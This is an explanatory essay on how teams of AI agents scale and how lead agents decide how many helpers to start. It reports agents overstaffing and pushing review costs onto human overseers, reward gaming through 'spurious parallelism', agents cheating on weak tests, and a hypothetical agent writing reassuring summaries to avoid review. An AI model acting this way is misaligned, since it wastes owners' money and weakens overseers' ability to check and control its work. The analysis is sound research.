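Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and assume more than enough computing power to run them. There are then more agents than people can help, so human time is scarce and the agents without help work alone. If the agents know about as much as human workers, some people move from routine work into helping others. If the agents know as much as human managers, some managers move back into routine work. The most knowledgeable people benefit in both cases.

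But AI doesn't widen every manager's span. When the agents are only as good as ordinary workers, the best managers switch to supervising them. Some of these managers previously supervised humans who knew more than the agents and needed less help, so their spans shrink. Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, for technical or legal reasons. Compared with fully autonomous AI, total output is lower because some computing power stands idle, but the least knowledgeable people do better.

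The model ranks all knowledge on one scale, so a firm never has AI managing AI, because the manager would know nothing the worker didn't. In coding products, a lead agent does start and manage AI helpers, since a helper's separate context is useful even if the helper knows nothing new. *The Turing Valley* (2024) points out that a single scale also rules out problems that a person and an AI can solve only together because each knows something the other doesn't.

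For oversight, the bigger difficulty is that workers in the model always know when they are stuck. An agent that gets a wrong answer and believes it won't ask for help, so it takes none of the manager's time. Suppose the manager also spends a share *c* of the week checking each agent's work. The span becomes

1 / (*h*(1 − *z*) + *c*).

If checking takes one hour of a 40-hour week, *c* is 0.025. The span for agents that solve 90% of their problems then falls from 200 to 33, and the span can't exceed 40 even if agents never need help.

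The two models also differ on what happens when nobody checks an agent's work. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an agent that works alone and fails produces nothing, so the firm loses only the computing power. In Catalini and colleagues' model, unchecked work can use up resources and do hidden damage. A program that won't run fits the first model, while a contract missing a clause, unnoticed until a dispute, is closer to the second.

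## What happens to agent teams as they grow?

In November 2026, a thousand agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in little more than a day. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game without producing anything worth playing. Whether a larger team gets more done depends on the task, how the agents divide it, and how the result can be checked.

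Software managers learned decades ago that a bigger team can be slower. Frederick Brooks, who ran the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule programmers call Brooks's law. He gave three reasons. Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who are already behind, which is the Penrose effect within a single project. A larger team has more pairs of people who may need to talk. And some work can't be split up, so extra people don't speed it up.

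### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job. If workers can do a share *p* of the job at the same time, and the rest has to happen in sequence, *n* workers can finish at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one. When *p* is 0.9, five workers can be 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. When *p* is 0.5, the limit is twice as fast.

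*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 small programming tasks. In one set, 18 of the tasks were independent; in another, ten formed a chain; and in a third, 16 depended on each other. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance, so the agents didn't have to negotiate. Teams with mostly independent tasks finished about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent on average, while teams with mostly dependent tasks gained almost nothing. For two of the three models, even the speedup on mostly independent tasks was below Amdahl's limit, the maximum possible given how much of the work can be done in parallel. When the agents chose their own tasks, they ran into conflicts and spent more effort on communication.

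*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison from late 2025, measured the quality of agents' work rather than its speed. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. On financial analysis, teams with a lead agent scored 81% higher than single agents, because one helper could read a company's filings while others looked at its operations and the news. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted it. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Across all tasks, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average.

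Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower the score. This was the most robust result Kim and colleagues found. As models improve, single agents will pass that rate on more of today's tasks, so teams will probably be useful mainly for jobs too large for one agent.

The structure of the team affected how mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work these mistakes caused, taking a single agent as 1. The figure was 17.2 for teams whose agents worked separately and pooled their answers, 7.8 where they debated, and 4.4 where a lead agent checked their work first. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, with teams failing on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

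These experiments fixed total computation at about 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each new agent left less for the others. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little left to reason with. Fixing the total is a fair way to compare structures, but a company that adds agents usually pays for more computation as well. Their limit is therefore little guide to how large a well-funded team can usefully get.

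People can sometimes turn an indivisible job into a divisible one. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. There was no lead agent, so each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. While the tests listed hundreds of separate failures, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

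Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Each agent then saw different bugs, so all 16 were useful again. The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor, though it needed GCC for one step on one of them. A person had raised the number of agents the job could use from about one to 16 by redesigning the test.

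Searching for security flaws needs no such redesign, since one agent can miss a flaw without disrupting the others' work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

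Much of the swarm's lead over the independent agents may come from its freedom to choose where to search. The independent agents could search only the core directories, and about half of the swarm's findings were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. But the swarm's agents also built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 findings appeared on both lists, so an owner would benefit from running both methods.

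### Many agents on one codebase

Agents that build something together have to combine their work into a single product. Programmers usually keep the main version of their code in a shared repository. Contributors propose changes, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version.

Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a repository. The proportion of proposed changes that reached the main version fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the older models. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

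Agents running on newer models merged most of their changes. Those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so by hardly working together. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the most recent model in this part of the study, merged a high proportion of their changes while also working on each other's code.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. It told some swarms only to form teams, told others which teams to form, and in others made one agent chief executive and had it assign work to the rest. None of this made much difference, which may be because giving an agent a title doesn't divide up the work or settle which change to merge first. The games were bad in every version, with confusing interfaces and a pace no person could follow. The proportion of merged changes therefore measures how well the agents coordinated,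 and a swarm can score well on it while building something useless.

Better software around the agents can help as much as a better model. In January 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for a week to build a web browser. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agents worked as planners, workers and judges, and that the company's chief executive said the browser "kind of works". Lin later wrote for Cursor, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, that the browser fell far short of polished software.

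Cursor then rebuilt the system and compared it with the old one on a new task, recreating the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both used the same models and time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 changes in about two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a hidden test set.

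In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the same file, which accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts. Planners unaware of each other also designed the same component more than once, so the program contained three separate SQL packages. An overseer judging by activity would have thought the old swarm about 70 times as productive as the new one.

Lin attributes the improvement to several changes combined. Planners now make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. They must also ensure that no two groups of workers decide the same question. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own. Workers can flag a file that has grown too big, and another agent then splits it while the system blocks new changes to it. Cursor didn't test these measures separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

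Smaller experiments also suggest that careful merging lets teams grow. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents worked on separate copies of the code, and their changes entered the main version only after passing tests. On a set of programming projects, a team of Claude 4.5 agents working this way scored 59.1%, compared with 53.1% for a single agent. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) points out that more separate copies cause more conflicts, and it has agents resolve each conflict while the relevant reasoning is still in their context. With this method, scores kept rising as the maximum number of agents went from two to eight.

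Information can be harder to share than code. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and split the facts so that the ones all four knew pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running most models were right in only 17% to 36% of cases, because agents held back facts only they knew or the others stuck with the apparent consensus. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time.

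Agents can fail to share a limited resource well even when they aren't working on the same product. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents started programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

Agents that run the same model are prone to this because they tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first copy of the code the same name. People often divide up work without discussing it because they have different habits and interests, but agents running the same model need a rule or a shared record to differentiate them.

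### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Agents did this twice in 2026, with teams of very different sizes.

In August, dozens of agents wrote the first formal proof in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens, and Anthropic published it in September. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement in the proof and the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could see which pieces were ready to work on and search for existing results to reuse. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory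 at Columbia University, also credits this shared structure with letting the agents work in parallel.

A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritize. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Before starting on an intermediate statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false statements.

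The second proof came in November from one lead agent and 999 helpers. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first proof had taken, and wrote a proof a seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. The lead agent split up the work, and the agents claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary database. Each agent needed its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power.

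The second team was about nine times as fast, but it differed in more than size. It used a newer model and started with 47 results that the first team had already proved, plus a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. Anthropic's researchers had therefore done some of the planning before the lead agent began. Mathematicians had also known for three decades how the proof breaks down into parts, which made the job unusually easy to divide.

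People also set the headcount. The run shows that a lead agent can put 999 helpers to use, but not that it would have asked for that many or that 200 would have taken much longer. Agents wrote an average of only about two million tokens each in nearly 29 hours, so some helpers may have spent much of that time waiting, though Lean's checks also take time.

Lean mattered even more than the headcount. A person who reads 40 lines of code a minute, the fastest speed mentioned earlier, would need about two and a half years working full-time to read the 13 million lines of the first proof. Nobody had to, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. The agents don't have to check each other's work either, which saves a great many conversations when there are 1,000 of them. A helper can build on a theorem as soon as Lean has accepted it, without knowing which agent proved it or how.

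Anthropic could easily check that the agents had proved the right theorem, because its statement fits on one line and could be compared with the version already in Lean's main library. Few jobs have a goal that can be stated so briefly. Carlini put most of the effort on the compiler project into improving its tests, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are not nearly perfect. New features kept breaking old ones until Carlini added a check that blocked such changes. The compiler eventually passed 99% of most standard test suites, but the programs it produced still ran slower than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Weak tests can also lead agents to cheat, and the cheating may spread from agent to agent, as a later section describes.

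### The cost of ten thousand agents

The largest team reported so far, by OpenAI, had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports the team's proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this question for about 90 years. The team found the proof within 88 hours of the first launch. Checking it in Lean, which required another model to write a formal version, took 17 more hours.

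OpenAI's researchers steered this effort more than Anthropic's did in the November run. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, since nobody knew whether the answer was yes or no. After about 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. They later used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others, including the group that eventually succeeded.

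The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message. A team this large can work only if most agents don't need to communicate with most of the others.

OpenAI's executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, but OpenAI used an internal model whose costs it hasn't published.

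The table compares the runs for which OpenAI and Anthropic have published size and output. The last column shows the tokens divided by the number of agents running at once.

| Job | Agents at once | Time | Output tokens | Tokens per agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 140 million | 9 million |
| Fermat, first proof | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | – |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | 2 million |
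| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 13 million |

None of these projects included a second run that differed only in headcount, so they can't show what the last thousand agents added. Smaller studies that varied headcount all found that total cost rises with it. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, increasing the maximum from two agents to eight raised the cost from $199 to $429. Scores improved, but the work took about 13 hours either way.

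Adding agents does not always improve a team's results. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that larger teams usually did better over a series of tasks, but with one model a team of three beat a team of five. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models finished more tasks in total when the team doubled from 10 agents to 20, but their efficiency fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency dropped from 99.8% to 73.2%, as agents struggled to deal with requests and submit finished work in time.

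*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) suggests that there may be a best team size. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, and tokens per agent were usually lowest with about eight agents. But the owner pays for the whole team's tokens, and that total rose with each increase in team size. A low figure per agent may also mean that some agents had little to do. The result shows where coordination starts to take up more of each agent's effort, but it doesn't establish how many agents are worth paying for.

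The price of the agents matters as well as their number. Cursor's SQLite runs produced similar quality for between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on the models. The cheapest run used an expensive model for the planners and a cheap one for the workers, which cost $411 in total. When GPT-5.5 did both jobs, the workers alone cost $9,373. Cheap workers make it affordable to start many more agents, provided the planners' instructions are clear enough for a weaker model to follow.

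### Does Brooks's law apply to agents?

Of Brooks's points, the one about teaching newcomers applies least to agents. A new agent still has to learn how the project works, and Carlini's agents spent significant time on this at the start of every session. But they learned from notes and progress files, so no other agent had to stop work to explain. Bringing in a new agent therefore mostly uses that agent's own tokens. It uses more if the notes are poor, as Anthropic found when the first Fermat team lost track of its project.

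Communication still limits teams of agents, but not in the same way as teams of people. Brooks worried about the number of pairs because people keep much of what they know in their heads and have to ask each other for it. Agents can put what they know in a graph, a database or a design document that all of them read, so the 1,000 agents on Fermat's Last Theorem could manage without 499,500 separate relationships. Merging is harder to avoid, because when two agents change the same file in incompatible ways, somebody has to choose between the changes or combine them. The old Cursor swarm created these conflicts faster than it could resolve them.

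Brooks's remedy was a "surgical team", in which one person does the critical work and a few specialists support them. Wu and colleagues tried a version for agents, with a coordinator that assigned tasks and limited which agents could communicate with each other. It matched other ways of organising agents on quality and token use but took longer, presumably because so much had to pass through the coordinator.

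Adding agents doesn't speed up work that can't be divided, just as adding people doesn't. Sixteen agents did no better than one on the Linux kernel until Carlini split up the task, and teams did worse than single agents at Minecraft planning. Faster or cheaper agents don't change this, because Amdahl's limit depends only on the share of the work that has to happen in sequence.

Brooks's law is about adding people to a project already under way, and almost all of these experiments started with a full team. OpenAI's researchers came closest to testing it when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through. The new agents got the solution to the related problem in a prompt, and the enlarged team succeeded within days. OpenAI didn't continue with the original agents alone for comparison, so nobody knows how much the new agents helped, but they clearly didn't do the damage Brooks would have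 expected from thousands of new programmers.

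## Will agents create more agents than the work needs?

In the Fermat and Navier–Stokes runs, people decided roughly how many agents to use. When a lead agent decides, it may start helpers that add little to the result, leaving the owner with a larger bill and more work to check. Human organisations overstaff, and the best-known explanations are that officials and managers gain personally from having more people under them. Agents have few of these motives, but parts of each explanation would hold even if nobody were ambitious.

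### Why human organisations overstaff

*Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955) gives a half-joking account of why the number of officials grows whether or not they have more to do. An official called A feels overworked and asks for two assistants, because an equal would become a rival for promotion and a single assistant would end up almost as important as A. In time each assistant also needs two assistants, and seven people do the work that A once did alone. All seven are busy because they draft, amend and pass on each other's papers. A goes home later than before, after correcting a letter until it matches what A would have written alone.

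Parkinson's evidence came from the British Admiralty, which ran the navy.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

The Admiralty had one official for every 73 sailors in 1914 and one for every 28 in 1928. The extra officials may have been needed, because submarines and aircraft had made the navy more complicated. Parkinson replied that new technology should have added staff mainly in the dockyards, where the number of officials grew only half as fast. But planning and buying new weapons also takes office staff.

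The first half of the theory assumes that officials want promotion and fear rivals. A lead agent has no career, and its helpers normally report back and stop, so it has no obvious reason to do either. The second half, that officials make work for each other, doesn't require a motive. Every extra helper writes a report that the lead agent has to read, and may change files that other helpers are using. The agents in Cursor's old swarm, which had more merge conflicts than changes, made work for each other much as the officials in A's office did.

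*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) presents a formal model in which the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget, because pay, power, reputation and the ability to hand out jobs all rise with it. The bureau also has a strong bargaining position, because the legislature pays one sum for a whole programme and can't easily buy just part of it.

In Niskanen's numerical example, the public would pay about 200 for the first unit of a service and 1 less for each further unit. A competitive industry would supply 100 units, worth 15,000, for 10,000. The bureau supplies about 167 units, which are worth 19,444 and cost the same amount. Its last unit is worth 33 and costs 158. The legislature still accepts the whole output, because the early units are worth enough to cover the loss on the later ones.

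Niskanen thought that even an official who cares mainly about the public good would want a larger budget, because it makes more good work possible. A lead agent that developers have trained to do its task well is in a similar position, even though it has no salary or patronage to gain. The all-or-nothing bargain also applies to agents. An overseer who approves a whole workflow sees only the combined result and the total cost, and may not notice that the last forty agents weren't useful if the first ten were very useful.

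The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy later objected that senior officials often prefer a small, influential office to a large one, because a big staff brings risk and tedious management. This preference restrains some human empire-builders. Agents have no known equivalent of it either.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) explained why managers expand their firms beyond the most profitable size. Growth puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions also have to keep creating higher posts for them. The temptation to expand is greatest when a firm has free cash flow, the cash left after it has funded every worthwhile project.

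Jensen's main example is the oil industry after prices rose tenfold in the 1970s. The companies had plenty of cash and too much capacity, but they kept spending heavily on exploration. Estimates of what they gained from each dollar spent on exploration ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they didn't know how to run, including a retailer and an office equipment maker. Jensen's remedy was debt, because interest payments take away the cash that managers would otherwise waste.

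A subscription to a coding agent can create something like free cash flow. If unused allowance expires each week, starting another helper seems to cost nothing. Developers can also reproduce the link between growth and pay by rewarding a lead agent during training for the number of helpers it starts. The developers of the Kimi K2.5 model did this deliberately, for reasons described below.

### A cost the lead agent doesn't pay

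A lead agent can create too many helpers even if it has no selfish goals. This can happen when another helper improves its performance, by whatever measure its developers use, while part of the burden falls on someone else. Economists call such a burden an externality, and here it is the demand on the overseer's attention.

Suppose a job contains 180 minutes of work that any number of helpers can share equally, and the overseer needs ten minutes to review each helper's work. Nine helpers finish in 20 minutes and ten finish in 18. The tenth helper saves two minutes of running time but adds ten minutes of human review, so the overseer finishes eight minutes later.

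| Helpers | Running time | Review time | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 180 minutes | 10 minutes | 190 minutes |
| 4 | 45 minutes | 40 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 10 | 18 minutes | 100 minutes | 118 minutes |
| 20 | 9 minutes | 200 minutes | 209 minutes |

Four helpers are best for the overseer, and 20 are worse than one. But if developers judge the lead agent only by how soon the helpers finish, every extra helper improves its score, so it does best by starting as many as the harness allows.

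Penrose's managers had a reason to stop hiring sooner, because they had to train the recruits themselves. Even Parkinson's official A works late because of the extra staff. A lead agent uses some of its own context to read its helpers' reports, so it takes on a small part of the extra work, but the overseer has to find the ten minutes.

The ten minutes of review per helper is an assumption, and for some jobs it is far too high. If helpers divide up the same code, the overseer has the same number of lines to read however many agents wrote them. The rest of the review grows with headcount, such as finding out what each helper assumed, spotting duplicated work and checking where the parts join. If that took only one minute per helper, the tenth helper would be worth having and the best number would be about 13. A lead agent that ignores review time would create the same number of helpers whether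 each one added one minute of review or ten.

Ignoring the overseer's time can also make a team too small. Suppose nine helpers are running and a tenth would test their work instead of taking on a share of it. The tenth helper would add five minutes to the running time but cut the overseer's review from 90 minutes to 60. The overseer would finish 25 minutes sooner, provided the tests are reliable. A lead agent judged by running time would not start this helper.

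### Too many helpers and too few

The clearest published account of overstaffing is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025. It describes Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts helpers to look into different aspects of a question. In early versions, agents made errors such as starting 50 helpers for a simple query, searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracting each other with too many updates. The distraction fits the second half of Parkinson's theory, that officials make work for each other, although no promotions were involved.

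Some of the wasted work came from poor briefing. A lead agent might tell its helpers to research the semiconductor shortage without giving further detail. In one case, one helper looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025, so three agents did the work of two. Nobody could have detected this duplication from the headcount alone.

Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves, so it wrote staffing rules into the lead agent's prompt. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may get two to four helpers with 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 calls in all. Complex research may use more than ten helpers with clearly separate responsibilities. The lead agent still has to decide which kind of question it has received. Anthropic reports that the rules help prevent agents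 from putting too much effort into simple queries, but gives no figures for team sizes before and after it added them.

Anthropic also had good reasons to encourage large teams. A lead agent with helpers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. If using more tokens usually improves the answer, a lead agent judged by its answers will tend to do better with more helpers. However, Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times as many for single agents.

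The prompt pushed the headcount up as well as down. *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a commentary on the article, quotes a passage that requires the lead agent to start with several helpers at once, typically three, unless the query is straightforward. Running three to five helpers in parallel, each using several tools at a time, had cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. The size of these teams therefore reflected the prompt Anthropic's engineers wrote as well as the model's judgement.

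The Chinese company Moonshot AI had the opposite problem when it trained Kimi K2.5. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a lead agent in training can do everything itself even when using helpers would be faster, a failure the report calls "serial collapse". Helpers' results arrive late and vary in quality, so the lead agent gets little evidence early in training that delegating is worthwhile.

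Moonshot therefore added two temporary rewards to the usual one for a good result. The lead agent's reward was

*λ*₁*P* + *λ*₂*F* + *T*,

where *P* rewards starting helpers, *F* rewards the share of helpers that finish their subtasks, and *T* measures success on the whole task. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ determine how much the first two count. With *P* alone, a lead agent could score well by starting many helpers without dividing up the work sensibly, which *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism". *F* is there to prevent this, although a helper with a trivial task will usually finish it too. Moonshot reduced both weights to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result counted.

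*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, lists creating more agents than the work needs among five failures that recur in published work. Another is free-riding, where an agent contributes almost nothing but receives the same credit as the rest of the team.

Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, measured in "critical steps". These are the lead agent's own steps plus, at each stage, the steps of whichever helper takes longest. Suppose a lead agent takes one step to start six helpers, and each works for ten steps. The run has 11 critical steps, although the agents take 61 steps altogether. If the lead agent starts twelve helpers instead, and the extra six repeat the same work, the total rises to 121 but the critical steps stay at 11. This measure neither rewards nor penalizes the extra helpers, but the owner would pay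 for nearly twice as many steps, and somebody might have to reconcile twelve reports.

Training made the lead agent better at using a team. *Kimi K2.5* reports that, on broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But the training reward has no term for the time a person spends reading the results.

### How well models choose the size of a team

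*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on 400 problems of eight kinds, from downloading batches of files to finding the cause of a system failure. Each lead agent could choose its helpers' roles, tasks and underlying models. The researchers recorded how many helpers each lead agent ran at once, how much time this saved and what the run cost.

Running more helpers did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 had the most running at once on average, but it saved no more time with them than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 also came ninth of the ten in average accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B came third despite also running many at once, so the reward for starting helpers may not explain Kimi K2.5's low accuracy.

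Higher spending improved results on mathematics and file downloads. On five of the other six kinds of problem, it often didn't, and some cheap runs did almost as well as the best. Gao and colleagues also found that the models were better at dividing and assigning work than at combining the results. A lead agent with this weakness can easily start more helpers than it can use.

A high figure for time saved can mean that a team is fast or that it is doing a lot of unnecessary work. Gao and colleagues compare how long all the agents' work would have taken in sequence with how long the run took. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains lead agents and helpers together, uses a similar ratio based on steps. In the example above, six helpers give a ratio of 61 to 11, or about 5.5. Adding six more that repeat the same work raises it to 11, although the job finishes no sooner. *From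 Delegation to Coordination* at least divides the training reward according to what each helper's report contributed, which helps to distinguish useful helpers from idle ones.

SwarmBench can't show whether a model would work alone when a task needs no helpers, because the benchmark required lead agents to delegate and didn't let them use tools or answer alone. This gap matters because Kim and colleagues found that teams often do worse than a single agent on tasks the single agent already does well. A better test would let a model choose its headcount, then repeat the same job with smaller and larger teams, and count the hours people spend checking the results.

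The models in SwarmBench are also several releases old, but newer ones still create too many agents. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the model released in November 2026, lists sessions that "start more subagents than the task needs" among the behaviours developers may notice, and advises developers to set expectations for subagents. Because the guide is a troubleshooting list, it shows that the problem persists but not how common it is.

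A bill can also overrun when every helper is useful. In Autokaam's *Claude Code Subagents in Practice*, an anonymous developer describes starting 19 helpers, each of which loaded about 50,000 tokens of context. Together they used roughly 950,000 input tokens and reached the developer's usage cap partway through the job. The developer blames the price of each helper rather than the number. The harness charged the full rate for every new context, but forked helpers could have reused already processed text for a fraction of the price. This is one person's account, but it illustrates an easily missed cost, the tokens each helper uses on its briefing before it does any work.

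### What prices, budgets and training can correct

Charging a lead agent for tokens gives it a reason not to start useless helpers, but the charge leaves out the larger cost, which is the overseer's time. Suppose the tenth helper in the earlier example uses $1 of tokens and ten minutes of the overseer's time, at $60 an hour. The helper costs $11, but the lead agent's budget covers only $1 of that. If the price of tokens halves, the same budget pays for twice as many helpers, and each still needs $10 of the overseer's time. Prices can differ a good deal, since Cursor's most expensive SQLite run cost nearly eight times as much as its cheapest.

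Cheaper helpers may therefore make this form of overstaffing worse. Autokaam suggests using the savings from reused context to run more agents on the same allowance, which makes sense for a developer limited by tokens. An overseer who is already behind on reviewing would do better to keep the same headcount and save the money.

A tight budget can still help in the way Jensen thought debt would. Companies that need outside money have to let investors examine their plans. A lead agent with enough budget for four helpers would have to ask the overseer before starting a fifth, and the overseer could then find out what the fifth is for. But answering each request takes the overseer's attention, so a budget that is too tight uses up the attention it was supposed to save.

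Instructions are easy to change and can roughly account for review. Anthropic's staffing rules could allow fewer helpers for work that people have to read than for work a program can check. Gao and colleagues improved several models' performance by extracting lessons from earlier runs and adding them to the lead agent's context. If the records of those runs included how long people spent on review, the lessons could cover review time too.

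Training could go further and subtract an estimate of human review time from the reward. Developers would first need to know how long people take to check different kinds of work. They would also have to choose the measure carefully, as Moonshot did with its reward for starting helpers. If they based the penalty on the minutes the overseer actually spends, a lead agent would score best when the overseer checked nothing. It could raise its score by writing short, reassuring summaries and asking fewer questions, whether or not the work was sound. Basing the penalty on the time a proper review should take would be safer, but someone would have to estimate that time for each job.

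Even a good estimate for one job leaves out the overseer's other jobs. Suppose five lead agents work for the same person, and each correctly works out that four helpers are best for its task. The overseer now has 20 helpers' work to review, which takes 200 minutes, although each lead agent allowed for only 40. The last job waits 160 minutes before the overseer starts to review it. If its lead agent had known about the queue, it could have used a single helper. The work would have taken 180 minutes instead of 45 but still have been ready 25 minutes before the overseer got to it, and the review would have taken 10 minutes instead of 40.

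## Which parts of oversight fail when agents control their own expansion?

Each of the five lead agents in the last example chose a sensible number of helpers, but their overseer learned about the helpers only when 20 agents' work was waiting for review. This seldom happens when a company hires people. A manager who wants another employee usually has to describe the job and explain why the existing staff can't do it. Somebody with a budget agrees to pay, and the company assigns the new employee to a named supervisor.

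Companies require approval for new hires mainly to control spending, but it also helps with oversight. Before a new employee starts work, at least two people know that the job exists, what it is for and who will answer for it. A request can also reveal a problem elsewhere. If the accounts department asks for a fifth bookkeeper, the owner may decide to look at the accounts before approving the hire.

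Hiring procedures help ensure that somebody knows who works in an organization and why. An overseer loses this safeguard when a lead agent can start helpers without asking. The procedures were never very good at keeping numbers down, since the Admiralty's 1,569 additional officials presumably all had approved posts.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five agents that can start helpers. Where the model decides when to start a helper, the same agent both requests and approves it. Reid and colleagues point out that human organisations have long separated those two duties for important decisions. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) observe that agents now start and stop continually, often on the authority of other agents, with little human oversight of each change.

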